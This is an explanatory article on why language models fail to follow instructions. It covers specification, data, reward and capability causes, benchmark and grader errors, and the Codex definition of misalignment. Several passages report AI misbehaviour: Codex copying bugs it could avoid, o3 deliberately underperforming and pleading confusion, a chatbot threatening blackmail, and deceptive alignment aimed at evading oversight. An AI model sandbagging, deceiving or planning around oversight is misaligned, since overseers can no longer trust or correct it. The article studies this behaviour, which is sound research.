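# Why language models fail to follow instructions: telling training flaws from capability limits

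## Instruction-following failures and their possible causes

A large language model is a neural network that continues the text it receives, generating one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People steer it mainly with instructions. The user types some of them, and the company behind the application usually adds others in a system prompt, which is text that precedes the conversation and that users rarely see. An instruction-following failure is any output or action that does not do what an applicable instruction asked, whatever the cause. The definition includes actions because many models now run as agents, which send messages and change files as well as write answers.

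Suppose a user asks for advice on changing careers and adds, "Do not use bullet points." The model replies with nine bullet points. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, opens with a very similar case and reports that models often fail it. The output is plainly wrong, but it gives almost no clue to which of four main possible causes is responsible.

An instruction may leave room for doubt, such as whether a ban on bullet points also covers numbered lists or short lines that begin with a dash. If the prompt, or the developer's own written rules, are unclear or contradictory about what counts as compliance, the result is a *specification failure*. This explanation looks weak for "No bullet points", which is about as clear as instructions get, though at least one developer recommends other wordings. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering*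 lists "NEVER use bullet points" as a less effective prompt, and its *Claude 4 best practices* recommends asking for flowing prose paragraphs instead of forbidding markdown, the simple code that produces bullets and headings. A new wording can fix the failure even if the old one was clear, so the fix alone does not prove that the prompt was unclear.

A model may also fail to follow an instruction because its training examples taught it a habit, or a false cue, that overrides the instruction. This is a *data failure*, and *Inverse IFEval* favours this explanation. People who write example answers for training aim for tidy, readable formats, so a model trained on thousands of their answers uses those formats whether or not the user wants them.

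The examples may also have been fine but the scoring flawed. Much of a model's later training consists of generating answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores favoured lists and did not penalise broken instructions, then this training produced the bullets. In an *optimisation failure*, the reward or the training procedure favoured behaviour that neglects the instruction.

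Finally, the model may be unable to comply. A *capability limit* means that it cannot comply reliably even when the instruction is clear and it has help to do its best. For bullet points this is hard to believe, since the same model writes ordinary paragraphs in other conversations. Change the instruction to "write exactly 180 words" and it becomes more plausible. Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CAPITU*, a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, found exact word counts the hardest of their 59 instruction types, with an average success rate of 21.1% across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 148 words where the prompt demanded 180. But GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning followed every counting instruction in the test, so whatever the limit is, it does not belong to language models in general. (How much help has to fail before "cannot" is the right word is a harder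 matter than it looks.)

The cause matters because each one needs a different repair. If the prompt is unclear, the user can rewrite it, perhaps in a minute. If the model learned a habit from bad examples, developers need to replace those examples and train it again. If the reward is at fault, more training will not help until they change the reward. A real limit calls for a stronger model or a tool such as a word counter. A company that mistakes a habit for an inability may wait for a bigger model, train it on the same examples, and get the same failure. The causes can also combine. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that surprising behaviour rarely has a single source, since data, training goals, surrounding software and the conversation all interact.

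### Unclear prompts and unclear rules

Specification failures come from unclear prompts and from unclear rules, and the damage differs.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, has good examples of unclear prompts. One instruction told the agent to "finalize" something, which could mean save it or send it. Across five cases with ambiguous verbs like this, no model pointed out the ambiguity. A Claude Opus model took "finalize" to mean save, which happened to be the less risky reading, and the paper calls this "safety-by-luck". In another case, the user asked for World Bank data without giving a year, and Gemini 3 Flash picked 2020 without saying so. If the user had wanted a different year, the model's wrong guess would have looked like disobedience. The user could still fairly complain that the model should have asked.

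Some failures may come from the developer's rules. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to format every answer for quick scanning, while the user forbids bullet points. Which instruction applies depends on the instruction hierarchy, the order of authority among developer, user and tool instructions when they conflict. If the developer's formatting rule clearly outranks the user's request, using bullets is not a failure. If the rules don't cover the conflict, or contradict each other, no answer is clearly right. The user probably can't see this problem, can't fix it by rewording the request, and will run into it again in the next conversation. The same rules may also guide the people who write training examples and rate answers, in which case the gaps and contradictions affect training too.

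When a reward leaves out an instruction, the result is an optimisation failure, because the instruction and the rules were clear and only the training signal omitted them. People often call such a reward "misspecified", which can be confusing because it suggests that the instruction or the rules were unclear.

### What each stage of training can teach or spoil

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the true token more likely. In CSET's example, a model that confidently predicts "the" after "to be or not to" incurs a large penalty, and the adjustment makes "be" more likely. The model gains a great deal of knowledge and skill this way, but nothing in pretraining rewards following instructions. In ordinary text, a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions.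 *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) treats task competence and instruction following as separate, and notes that pretraining does not guarantee that a model will follow an instruction or work out the intended task.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model to imitate example responses to instructions, in the hope that it will also follow instructions not in the examples. A broad range of examples seems to matter. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared full sets of examples with smaller selections of better ones. The selections scored higher on knowledge and answer quality, but the full set scored higher on instruction following, which the paper attributes to its coverage.

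Fine-tuning can also cause failures by teaching a model conventions so strongly that it follows them even when instructed otherwise. On 13 prompts in the Portuguese benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 began its answer with a markdown heading when the prompt required a specific first word. In one case the heading began with the required word, "Observando", but the answer still failed because its first character was a "#". *Inverse IFEval* tests for this problem with 1,012 questions in Chinese and English that go against common training conventions. On its English questions about unusual formats, GPT-5 scored 72.7 out of 100 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 16.0. Such scores are consistent with the fine-tuning explanation but do not prove it, since a reward that favoured lists would produce the same pattern.

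The rewards used in training do favour lists. In learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then makes outputs with a higher predicted reward more likely. If the raters mark down disobedience, this stage teaches instruction following. But a reward model can easily learn to favour formatting instead. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model trained on a baseline set of comparisons scored the list version of an answer higher 51% of the time. When the researchers mixed in list-favouring comparisons amounting to 0.14% of the data, the figure rose to 71.5%, and with 0.7% it rose to 77.5%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced several such biases, including one for list-like structure, to the training data of widely used reward models.

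A biased reward blurs the line between data and optimisation failures, because the reward was learned from data. A sensible rule is to classify the failure by how the fault reached the language model. If the model uses bullets because it imitated bulleted examples, that is a data failure, but if a biased reward pushed it towards bullets, that is an optimisation failure, even though fixing it may require cleaning the comparison data.

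In the remaining kind of training, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program scores the responses, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a reference or running tests on code. The instructions this can teach a model to follow are those a program can check, such as word counts. It can also teach a model to neglect other instructions. If the program checks only the final number, the model gets no reward for following a request to show its working in plain prose. The checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of their language,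 formatting or notation. Training with such a checker can push a model towards notation the checker can parse, even when the prompt asks for another.

CSET describes a case from April 2026 in which the compounding effects of two post-training processes (training after pretraining) left GPT models with a fixation on goblins. CSET also mentions a leaked system prompt with an instruction never to talk about goblins.

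### How researchers score compliance

The standard method of scoring instruction-following by program comes from IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They collected 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as "no commas", "at least 400 words" or "exactly N bullet points", and wrote 541 prompts that each contain one or more of them. A model gets one score for the share of instructions it follows and another for the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, so the original test no longer distinguishes well between strong models.

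Even simple checks can misjudge whether a model followed an instruction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that writes the sentence in bold has surely complied, but the asterisks used for bold type break an exact match. They therefore added a loose score, which checks eight versions of each answer, with and without the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and counts the instruction as followed if any version passes. The bolded answer then passes, but so do some answers that are too long, because deleting a line brings them under the limit, so Zhou and colleagues kept the strict score as well.

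A simple program can't tell whether a reply is polite, so researchers use another language model to judge tone, content and many other requirements. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh et al., 2026) tested such judges on 653 requirements that human annotators had labelled as met, partly met or not met. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the humans most often, on 85.8% of the requirements, but a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85.0%, because the annotators had given 555 of the 653 that label. On macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and has a maximum of 1, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637, while the judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.31. The judges can therefore detect violations, but not dependably, and they tend to mark partly met requirements as fully met. Their verdicts also varied across five runs on identical material, on about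 5% of the requirements for the same Claude judge and 35% for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

Language models used as judges can be too lenient or too strict. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which included prompts with five checkable instructions, a program found that 57.4% of answers to those prompts followed all five, while a GPT-4o judge put the figure at 81.5%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-Pro as a judge and prompted it to be conservative about formatting. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the judge had been too strict in every case where they disagreed with it. *Inverse IFEval* raised its judging accuracy from 88% to 98% by choosing a judge model for each type of instruction and rewriting the judges' prompts.

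### When the grader is wrong

A lenient grader misses failures, while a strict or broken one can report failures that didn't happen. The model's training data and rewards can't explain these false failures, because the grader caused them.

Some apparent failures to follow instructions are errors in the grading. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers of its test suite for coding agents, 24 of which caused correct work to fail. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Bonás and colleagues had a person blindly re-mark 100 of their program's verdicts. All 53 passes held up, but 8 of the 47 fail verdicts, about one in six, were wrong. Five of those came from the bullet-list checker, which required a minimum number of items that the prompt had never mentioned.

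Some IFEval items are faulty because of the grader, and others because of the prompt. Dong and colleagues found a prompt that asked for the "#" character at least four times, but the checker could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker was set to require fewer than six, so any response that followed the instruction failed. In other items, the prompt itself was wrong. One asked for exactly six asterisks but displayed seven, and another told the model to repeat a sentence word for word, including its commas, and also to avoid commas. No model could satisfy the request about commas, but this is a specification failure rather than a capability limit, because no possible response would comply.

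Grading errors are more common in tests of agents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared official verdicts with human ones on four families of tests for tool use and found that they disagreed in 9.8% to 30.5% of cases. Program graders and model judges both contributed to the disagreement. In a typical false failure, the agent did what the user wanted but left the simulated database in a slightly different state from the expected one. A simple remedy is to read a sample of the recorded failures alongside the exact prompt and the checker's settings, and to confirm that the serving software delivered the instruction to the model.

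Counting failures doesn't identify their causes, even if the grader is perfect. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) tested 13 models on 600 business queries from Yellow.ai, the company where they work, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. The totals ranged from 660 violations for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They interpret the pattern as a sign of "fundamental architectural limitations", but the totals can't support that conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash could have failed more often because of habits learned from its training examples, a reward that ignored business rules, a real inability, or vague rules that GPT-5 happened to interpret correctly more often. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one thing, such as the wording, the training examples, the reward or the amount of help, and see whether the failures go away.

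## What it means to say a model could have complied

A training flaw differs from a capability limit mainly in that the model could have done what the instruction asked. Testing for this requires a definition of "could have". OpenAI researchers proposed one in 2021 while evaluating Codex, a language model trained on public GitHub code that preceded the model behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

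### The Codex definition

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, call a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Without these two conditions, a weak model would count as misaligned every time it got something wrong.

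"Capable" here includes latent ability, which a model has but doesn't show under the ordinary prompt. Chen and colleagues give two ways to establish it. One is to get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than pretraining used, editing the network directly, or using some other technique that draws out an ability without adding a new one. The other is to show that the model can solve a different task that requires the same ability. Either is enough to show that a model is capable, but failing both doesn't show that it is incapable.

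One of their prompts asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the smallest number of changes that would make the list read the same in both directions. For the list 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 7, 9, 6, the answer is 4, because none of the four pairs match. Above this request, the prompt shows three other problems, each with a subtly buggy solution. In one, the function should sort the letters within each word, but a one-letter slip makes it sort the whole sentence every time.

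Suppose Codex then writes a function that skips the middle pair and returns 3. The user wanted working code (A) and got buggy code (B). To find out whether Codex could have written working code, we can replace the three buggy solutions with correct ones and run Codex again. If the new function returns 4 and passes the other tests, Codex had the ability. Codex must also be able to detect that this user wants working code. The researchers sometimes added a line telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, and they assumed that a little fine-tuning would enable Codex to detect such a line. This second requirement depends on that assumption, which is plausible but which they didn't test.

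The researchers ran this comparison on 158 programming problems. Codex wrote buggier code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The added instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap. They concluded that Codex was misaligned. Their main reservation was that the buggy examples might have been so unlike the training data that the model couldn't write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub has a lot of code with the same kinds of bug.

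Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, praised the experiment in his Alignment Newsletter because it showed a model that "knows" how to do what the user wants but isn't "motivated" to do it. A commenter objected to calling Codex "misaligned", arguing that it was working as intended: it had learned to produce the most probable continuation, and the most probable continuation of buggy code is more buggy code. Shah replied that he cared whether the model solved his problem, not what it was trained for, and that systems which exploit a badly designed reward are also doing what they were trained to do. Shah's standard seems right for instruction following, because the instruction determines what counts as a failure. But the commenter has a point about the repair, since nobody had trained Codex to follow instructions and there was therefore no such training to fix.

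### Two objections

Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition has problems but don't list them. Two problems came up in the replies to Beth Barnes's *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, a post offering to fund work on measuring misalignment in existing models.

First, the definition changes depending on what A and B are. If A is one particular output, such as a specific page of code, the model must be able to produce exactly that page and recognise when the user wants it. Few models would meet this condition, and it's hard to see why it would matter. If A is a kind of output, such as "working code", the user prefers it only when everything else is equal. They may also want the code to be short and clear. A model that can write working code only by making it unreadable hasn't clearly failed to do its best, so the critic wouldn't conclude that it had until someone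 showed that the model could do better on everything the user wants, taken together.

One participant in the same discussion replied that the definition does contain an unstated "all else being equal", but doubted that this would change many conclusions about the models of the time. Ideally, A would be the best answer by the user's own standards and B would be every worse answer, but narrower categories are easier to study. The participant also warned that even a model that guesses at random will sometimes seem to know which kind of output the user wants. A researcher could pick out those cases and credit the model with an understanding it doesn't have, so the test has to cover many cases.

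This objection is stronger for instructions than for bugs, because a prompt often contains several instructions. A model might avoid bullet points in one test and write exactly 180 words in another, yet be unable to do both in the same answer. We can say it could have complied with the whole prompt only if we have seen it follow all the instructions together.

The second objection is that success at one task doesn't prove a model could do another, because an outside observer can't know that both require the same ability. For example, a model that writes verse in perfect metre may seem able to count syllables, but it may only have learned which phrases tend to fill a line. Even if it does keep some internal count, it may be unable to report the number when asked. The critic made this point by distinguishing doing arithmetic from outputting it. The observer can conclude only that the model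 contains enough information to do the task it completed.

The answer in the discussion was that the test does need some assumptions about what happens inside the model. An ability that the model has only in combination with something else may be close enough to count, since a little more thought or training could separate the two. The reply also suggested that an ability might affect a model's plans but not its words, much as people use subconscious knowledge that they can't express. That possibility matters more to someone worried about a model outwitting its developers than to a user who wants 180 words, because an ability that never affects the output can't help the model follow the instruction.

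Experiments can check part of the assumption. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures performance on a task in three conditions: with no help, with correct answers to the steps the task supposedly depends on, and with false answers to those steps. If neither the correct nor the false answers change performance, the task probably doesn't depend on those steps as the researchers thought. If the answers do change performance, the model uses the information when given it, but may still be unable to work it out alone. For a black-box model, getting it to comply is therefore usually better evidence that it could have complied than an inference from another task.

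### How much success, and how much help

The Codex definition doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as "capable". A model that hits exactly 180 words once in 50 tries has technically shown that it can, but no user would rely on it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this with two thresholds on the probability of a correct answer. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, the model practically cannot succeed. Above the higher one, it solves the task reliably enough to rule out lucky guesses. Many tasks fall between the two, where results vary from run to run and a plain "can" or "can't" is misleading.

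It is also unsettled how much help a model can receive and still count as capable. Pretraining uses so much text that fine-tuning on far less could still teach the model something new. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) treats an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. A model that begins to follow word counts after 500 training examples is therefore capable by the Codex test but not by this one. This disagreement is only about what "capable" means, and researchers can avoid it by reporting what help they gave and how often the model then succeeded. It is harder to determine whether brief retraining reveals an old ability or creates a new one.

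### Mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction based on what a system knew, rather than on what it could do, as in the Codex definition. It reserves "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and calls it a mistake if the system causes harm without realising it. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage.

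They use "know" very broadly. A system's behaviour counts as misaligned if it causes harm for an *intrinsic* reason that the designers wouldn't endorse, meaning a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. The model doesn't have to be able to put this factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. If a model jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

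Researchers in model forensics, who investigate why a model took a harmful or suspicious action, use a simpler distinction between a model that knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead, and one that didn't realise. *Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, tests such explanations by changing the model's environment and checking whether independent experiments agree.

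The two versions can classify the same output differently. One example is the nine bullet points given to a user who had forbidden them, if we ignore that the harm is trivial. If the cause was a habit learned from training examples, Shah and colleagues would count the output as misalignment, because the habit is an intrinsic reason that the developers wouldn't endorse. An investigator using the simpler version would want evidence that the model had registered the ban and recognised that it was breaking it. If the habit operated without that recognition, the output would look like a mistake.

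"Mistake" is also a broader category than "capability limit". The power-grid agent may have been able to protect the line and lacked only the maintenance record. Similarly, an agent may pick the wrong year because the user never gave one. So when an investigator shows that a model didn't know it was doing wrong, the model may have been unable to do better or may have lacked information that somebody should have supplied.

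"The model was confused" can also be too easy an explanation. In the comments on *Why did my model do that?*, a post about diagnosing models' behaviour, a researcher who had studied deliberate underperformance by OpenAI's o3 wrote that this objection came up extremely often, even though the model consistently recognised that pleading confusion was a way to get away with misbehaviour. Confusion is a hypothesis and should lead to a prediction, such as that a clearer prompt will stop the behaviour.

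Some definitions of misalignment require neither ability nor knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. Its example is an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user, which nobody had intended. This definition is reasonable for describing a hazard, but it can't separate a training flaw from an inability, because both can produce consistently wrong behavior.

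It also makes the label easy to apply after the fact. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly, so almost any bad result can later be described as unintended. Misalignment then explains every failure, so the explanation can't be tested. He proposes specifying the intention before looking at the outcome. This is fairly easy with an explicit instruction such as "no bullet points", which is written down before the model answers. It is harder when the instruction is "finalize" and the user decides only afterwards that it meant "save".

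### When a gap in training is an inability

A failure to follow instructions can be both a training flaw and a capability limit, because following instructions is itself a skill that models learn. Suppose a model's fine-tuning examples never included a prohibition. It has learned to write about whatever the prompt mentions, so when told "don't mention the price", it reliably mentions the price, however the instruction is worded. This model can't currently follow prohibitions because of a gap in its training data.

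In practice, the amount of training needed to fix a failure separates a training flaw from a capability limit. If a few hundred examples fix the problem, the model already had most of what it needed, such as an understanding of the word "don't" and the ability to leave a topic out. If the fix takes a large new training run, "capability limit" is the more useful description, even though different training could have prevented the failure. There is no natural boundary between these cases. Codex falls somewhere between them, since the verdict on it relied on fine-tuning that nobody had carried out.

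There is also a mathematical reason why behaviour alone can't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might infer what people want from what they do. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which represents its goals, and a planner *p*, which turns that reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), the rule for what the agent does in each situation.

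They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Also, for every planner and reward (*p*, *R*) that fit the behaviour, the reversed pair (−*p*, −*R*) fits equally well. In the bullet-point example, the model could be aiming to produce lists and doing it well, or aiming to avoid them and doing it very badly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

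Diagnosis is still possible despite this result, which applies to an observer who knows everything about an agent's behaviour but assumes nothing about how the agent works. Developers know what was in the training data, and they can reasonably assume, for instance, that three examples in a prompt won't teach a model to count from scratch. Any claim that a model "could have complied" needs some assumption of this kind, and whoever makes the claim should state it.

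### Several causes for one failure

Even with good assumptions, a failure may have no single cause. The Codex failures required buggy code in the prompt, buggy code in the training data, and a training objective that rewarded matching the two. They probably also required a model capable enough to detect the pattern, which would explain why the gap grew with model size. Removing any one of these should eliminate most of the effect.

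Shah and colleagues describe a more serious case, deceptive alignment, in which a system deliberately disempowers people to pursue a long-term goal that it knows they don't share. They think this can happen only if the reward or training data reinforces the wrong behaviour, the model learns an unintended goal that happened to fit its training, and the model is capable enough to plan around oversight. Greater ability is therefore part of the cause, as it is with Codex.

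When causes combine like this, the failures can't be divided neatly between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 40 of 100 vaguely worded prompts. Clearer wording would cut the failures to 10, and so would retraining on better examples with the old wording. Each repair prevents 30 failures, which adds up to 60, more than the original 40. Many of the failures needed both the vague wording and the bad habit, so either repair prevents them and the sum counts them twice.

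### What a test has to predict

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed test item as an observation, not a diagnosis. A small calculation shows what it takes to get from one to the other.

Suppose a model keeps missing an instruction to write exactly 180 words. The cause may be a habit, meaning the model can hit the number but training has made it favour other lengths, or a limit, meaning it can't control length that precisely. By Bayes' rule, the odds between these explanations after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

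The numbers below are illustrative, and the two explanations start out equally likely. The first test repeats the original prompt, and the second adds three sample answers of exactly 180 words each.

| Test and result | Probability if habit | Probability if limit | Likelihood ratio | Chance of habit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, wrong length | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 50% |
| With sample answers, exactly 180 words | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |
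| With sample answers, wrong length | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 30% |

Repeating the original prompt does not help identify the cause, because a training flaw and a capability limit would both produce the same failure. A thousand more failures would make the estimated failure rate more precise but would not change how likely one explanation is relative to the other.

The sample answers help separate the explanations, but a success is stronger evidence than another failure. A success makes the habit very likely, while another failure lowers its probability only to 30%, since a model with a strong habit could easily fail to follow three samples. This is why it's generally easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. The result also depends on how likely the habit was initially. If its probability had been only 10%, the same success would raise it to 57%.

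Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies again here, because the figures of 0.60 and 0.05 are assumptions about how an able model and an unable model would respond to help. Someone who thinks three samples could teach the skill would replace 0.05 with a much higher figure. If that figure were also 0.60, the test could not distinguish an able model from an unable one.

A test that separates one pair of explanations may not separate another. For instance, the habit could be a data failure or an optimisation failure. The model might follow the samples 60% of the time in either case, which would make the likelihood ratio between the two explanations 1. To tell them apart, researchers would need to look at the training itself, or change the examples or the reward and retrain the model.

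## Comparing skill at the task with obedience to the instruction

A model that breaks an instruction may have been unable to do the underlying task. A simple paired test checks for this. The researcher gives the model the same item in two prompts that differ only in the instruction, which is usual in one and unusual in the other. If the model solves the item under the usual instruction, it has the skill the task needs, so a failure under the unusual one must have some other cause.

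In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina used this design on three tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the usual instruction is to choose the correct option, and the unusual one is to choose an incorrect option. For sentiment, the model labels a text as positive or negative under the usual instruction and gives the opposite label under the unusual one. For arithmetic word problems, it gives the answer or twice the answer. Each task has three datasets, and each instruction has three wordings, some blunt and some that spell out the steps.

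The researchers scored every response against the true answer, whichever instruction the model had received. High accuracy under the unusual instruction therefore means the model failed to follow the instruction and kept giving right answers when the prompt asked for something else.

### The Instruction-Following Failure Rate

Let *y* be the true answer to an item, *s* the model's answer under the usual instruction, and *u* its answer under the unusual one. The Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) is the probability that the model still gives the true answer under the unusual instruction, counting only items it solved under the usual one:

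IFFR = P(*u* = *y* | *s* = *y*) = (items right under both instructions) ÷ (items right under the usual instruction)

An invented example with 100 questions and two models shows why the restriction to solved items matters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the usual instruction | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, still right when told to answer wrongly | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong under the usual instruction | 40 | 10 |
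| Of these, right when told to answer wrongly | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy under the unusual instruction | 50% | 50% |
| IFFR | 45/60 = 75% | 45/90 = 50% |

Despite the unusual instruction, Model A gave 45 of the 60 correct answers it could produce, while Model B gave 45 of 90. The IFFR reflects this difference, but accuracy under the unusual instruction makes the models look equally disobedient because it is the same for both.

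The IFFR has a different baseline for each task. A model that answered at random would score about 25% on four-option questions, 50% on sentiment, and close to zero on arithmetic, where a random number would almost never match the true answer. If the true answer is 12 and the model tries to double it but writes 26, it has failed to follow the instruction, yet the IFFR doesn't count the failure. A low IFFR on arithmetic can therefore come from obedience or from bad arithmetic.

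### Disobedience from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters

Farajidizaji and Raina tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, which share an architecture and post-training recipe and differ mainly in their number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network). The table gives the models' results, in percent, on one dataset per task: RACE-Middle (reading comprehension from school English exams), a collection of short informal texts labelled by sentiment, and MultiArith (arithmetic word problems).

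| Parameters | RACE-Middle accuracy | RACE-Middle IFFR | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment IFFR | MultiArith accuracy | MultiArith IFFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.15 | 95.72 | 88.08 | 95.71 | 8.70 | 60.69 |
| 2B | 81.11 | 97.97 | 89.80 | 89.80 | 5.93 | 21.51 |
| 4B | 90.62 | 80.74 | 90.03 | 29.45 | 48.33 | 19.91 |
| 9B | 92.76 | 25.09 | 89.34 | 20.04 | 78.33 | 5.19 |
| 27B | 95.01 | 4.15 | 90.24 | 2.74 | 97.04 | 17.73 |

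On RACE-Middle, the IFFR fell from 95.72% in the smallest model to 4.15% in the largest. The smallest model worked out the correct option and gave it. If the odd request had merely confused it into choosing at random, its IFFR would have been about 25%.

The MultiArith results are harder to interpret. The IFFR dropped to 5.19% at 9B and then rose to 17.73% at 27B, although the 27B model solved nearly every problem. Farajidizaji and Raina think the 27B model sometimes reverts to the familiar task, but there are other possible explanations. The 9B model made more arithmetic mistakes, which may have lowered its rate because an incorrect doubling doesn't count as a failure. One of the wordings also asks the model to return "2*x", and the scoring program takes the last number in the response, so a literal answer of "2*12" could count as 12. The 27B model's rate amounts to about 31 of 175 solved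 problems, so someone could read all 31 responses to see which explanation fits.

### Why larger models obey more

The sentiment results are the most informative because task skill barely changed. Accuracy under the usual instruction stayed between 88% and 91% at every model size, while the IFFR fell from 96% to 3%, so better reading of sentiment can't explain the drop. Unclear instructions can't explain much of it either, since the 27B model followed the same prompts that the 0.8B model ignored.

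So something other than task skill improved with size. This may be the ability to find an answer and change it without writing anything down. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning, and for multiple choice and sentiment they read the model's answer from the scores it gave to the possible first tokens. A small network might be able to recognise a positive review, and to give the opposite of "positive", but not to do both before its first word. That would be a capability limit, at least under these conditions. Alternatively, the small models may have been able to do both, but training had left them with a strong tendency to answer correctly and only a weak one to let an instruction override it.

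We can rule out a capability limit for one of the mid-sized models. On a set of sentences from financial news, the 9B model's IFFR averaged 57% over the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Three numbers between 0 and 100 can only have that average and spread if one is below about 7 and another is above about 84. The model therefore reversed the label nearly always under one wording and hardly ever under another, which shows that it had the ability but some wordings failed to elicit it. The 0.8B model's IFFR averaged 98% on the same sentences, so no wording worked nearly as well for it, and a capability limit remains possible.

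The five models shared a training recipe. If that means they were trained on similar examples, those examples can't be the only cause of the small models' failures, because the 27B model was trained on them too and mostly followed the instruction. The failures depended on both the training and the small size.

Codex showed the opposite trend, with larger models copying bugs from the prompt more than smaller ones did. The two results are compatible if size mainly makes a model better at whatever its training encouraged. Codex had learned to continue code in the style of the code before it, and the Qwen3.5 models had learned to follow instructions. If so, a developer can't count on a larger model to be more obedient unless its training rewards obedience.

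### Do fine-tuning habits explain Inverse IFEval?

*Inverse IFEval* has 1,012 questions covering eight types of instruction that go against common training conventions. The table shows English scores out of 100 for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

| Type | What the model has to do | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question Correction | Point out that none of the options is right | 34.8 | 5.9 |
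| Intentional Textual Flaws | Make a set number of typing errors | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Code without Comments | Write code without explaining it | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | Give advice without lists or paragraph breaks | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | Get only a set number of easy questions right | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Instructional Induction | Answer an easy question that resembles a standard hard one | 46.8 | 40.3 |
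| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | Obey only the last of several changing requests | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Counterfactual Answering | Answer from a passage that contains a false claim | 51.9 | 68.5 |
| Overall | | 40.3 | 54.2 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best overall English score in the original study, 75.7. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and 74.8 for GPT-5 mini, so some cheaper models score near or above that level.

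Reasoning helped overall, most of all when the model had to answer wrongly or avoid normal formatting. These two Qwen models also differ in their training, so the comparison isn't clean, but ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 also did best with its reasoning switched on and worst with it switched off. This makes it likelier that some of the small Qwen3.5 models' failures came from having no room to work. (How training a model to reason affects its obedience is a separate matter.)

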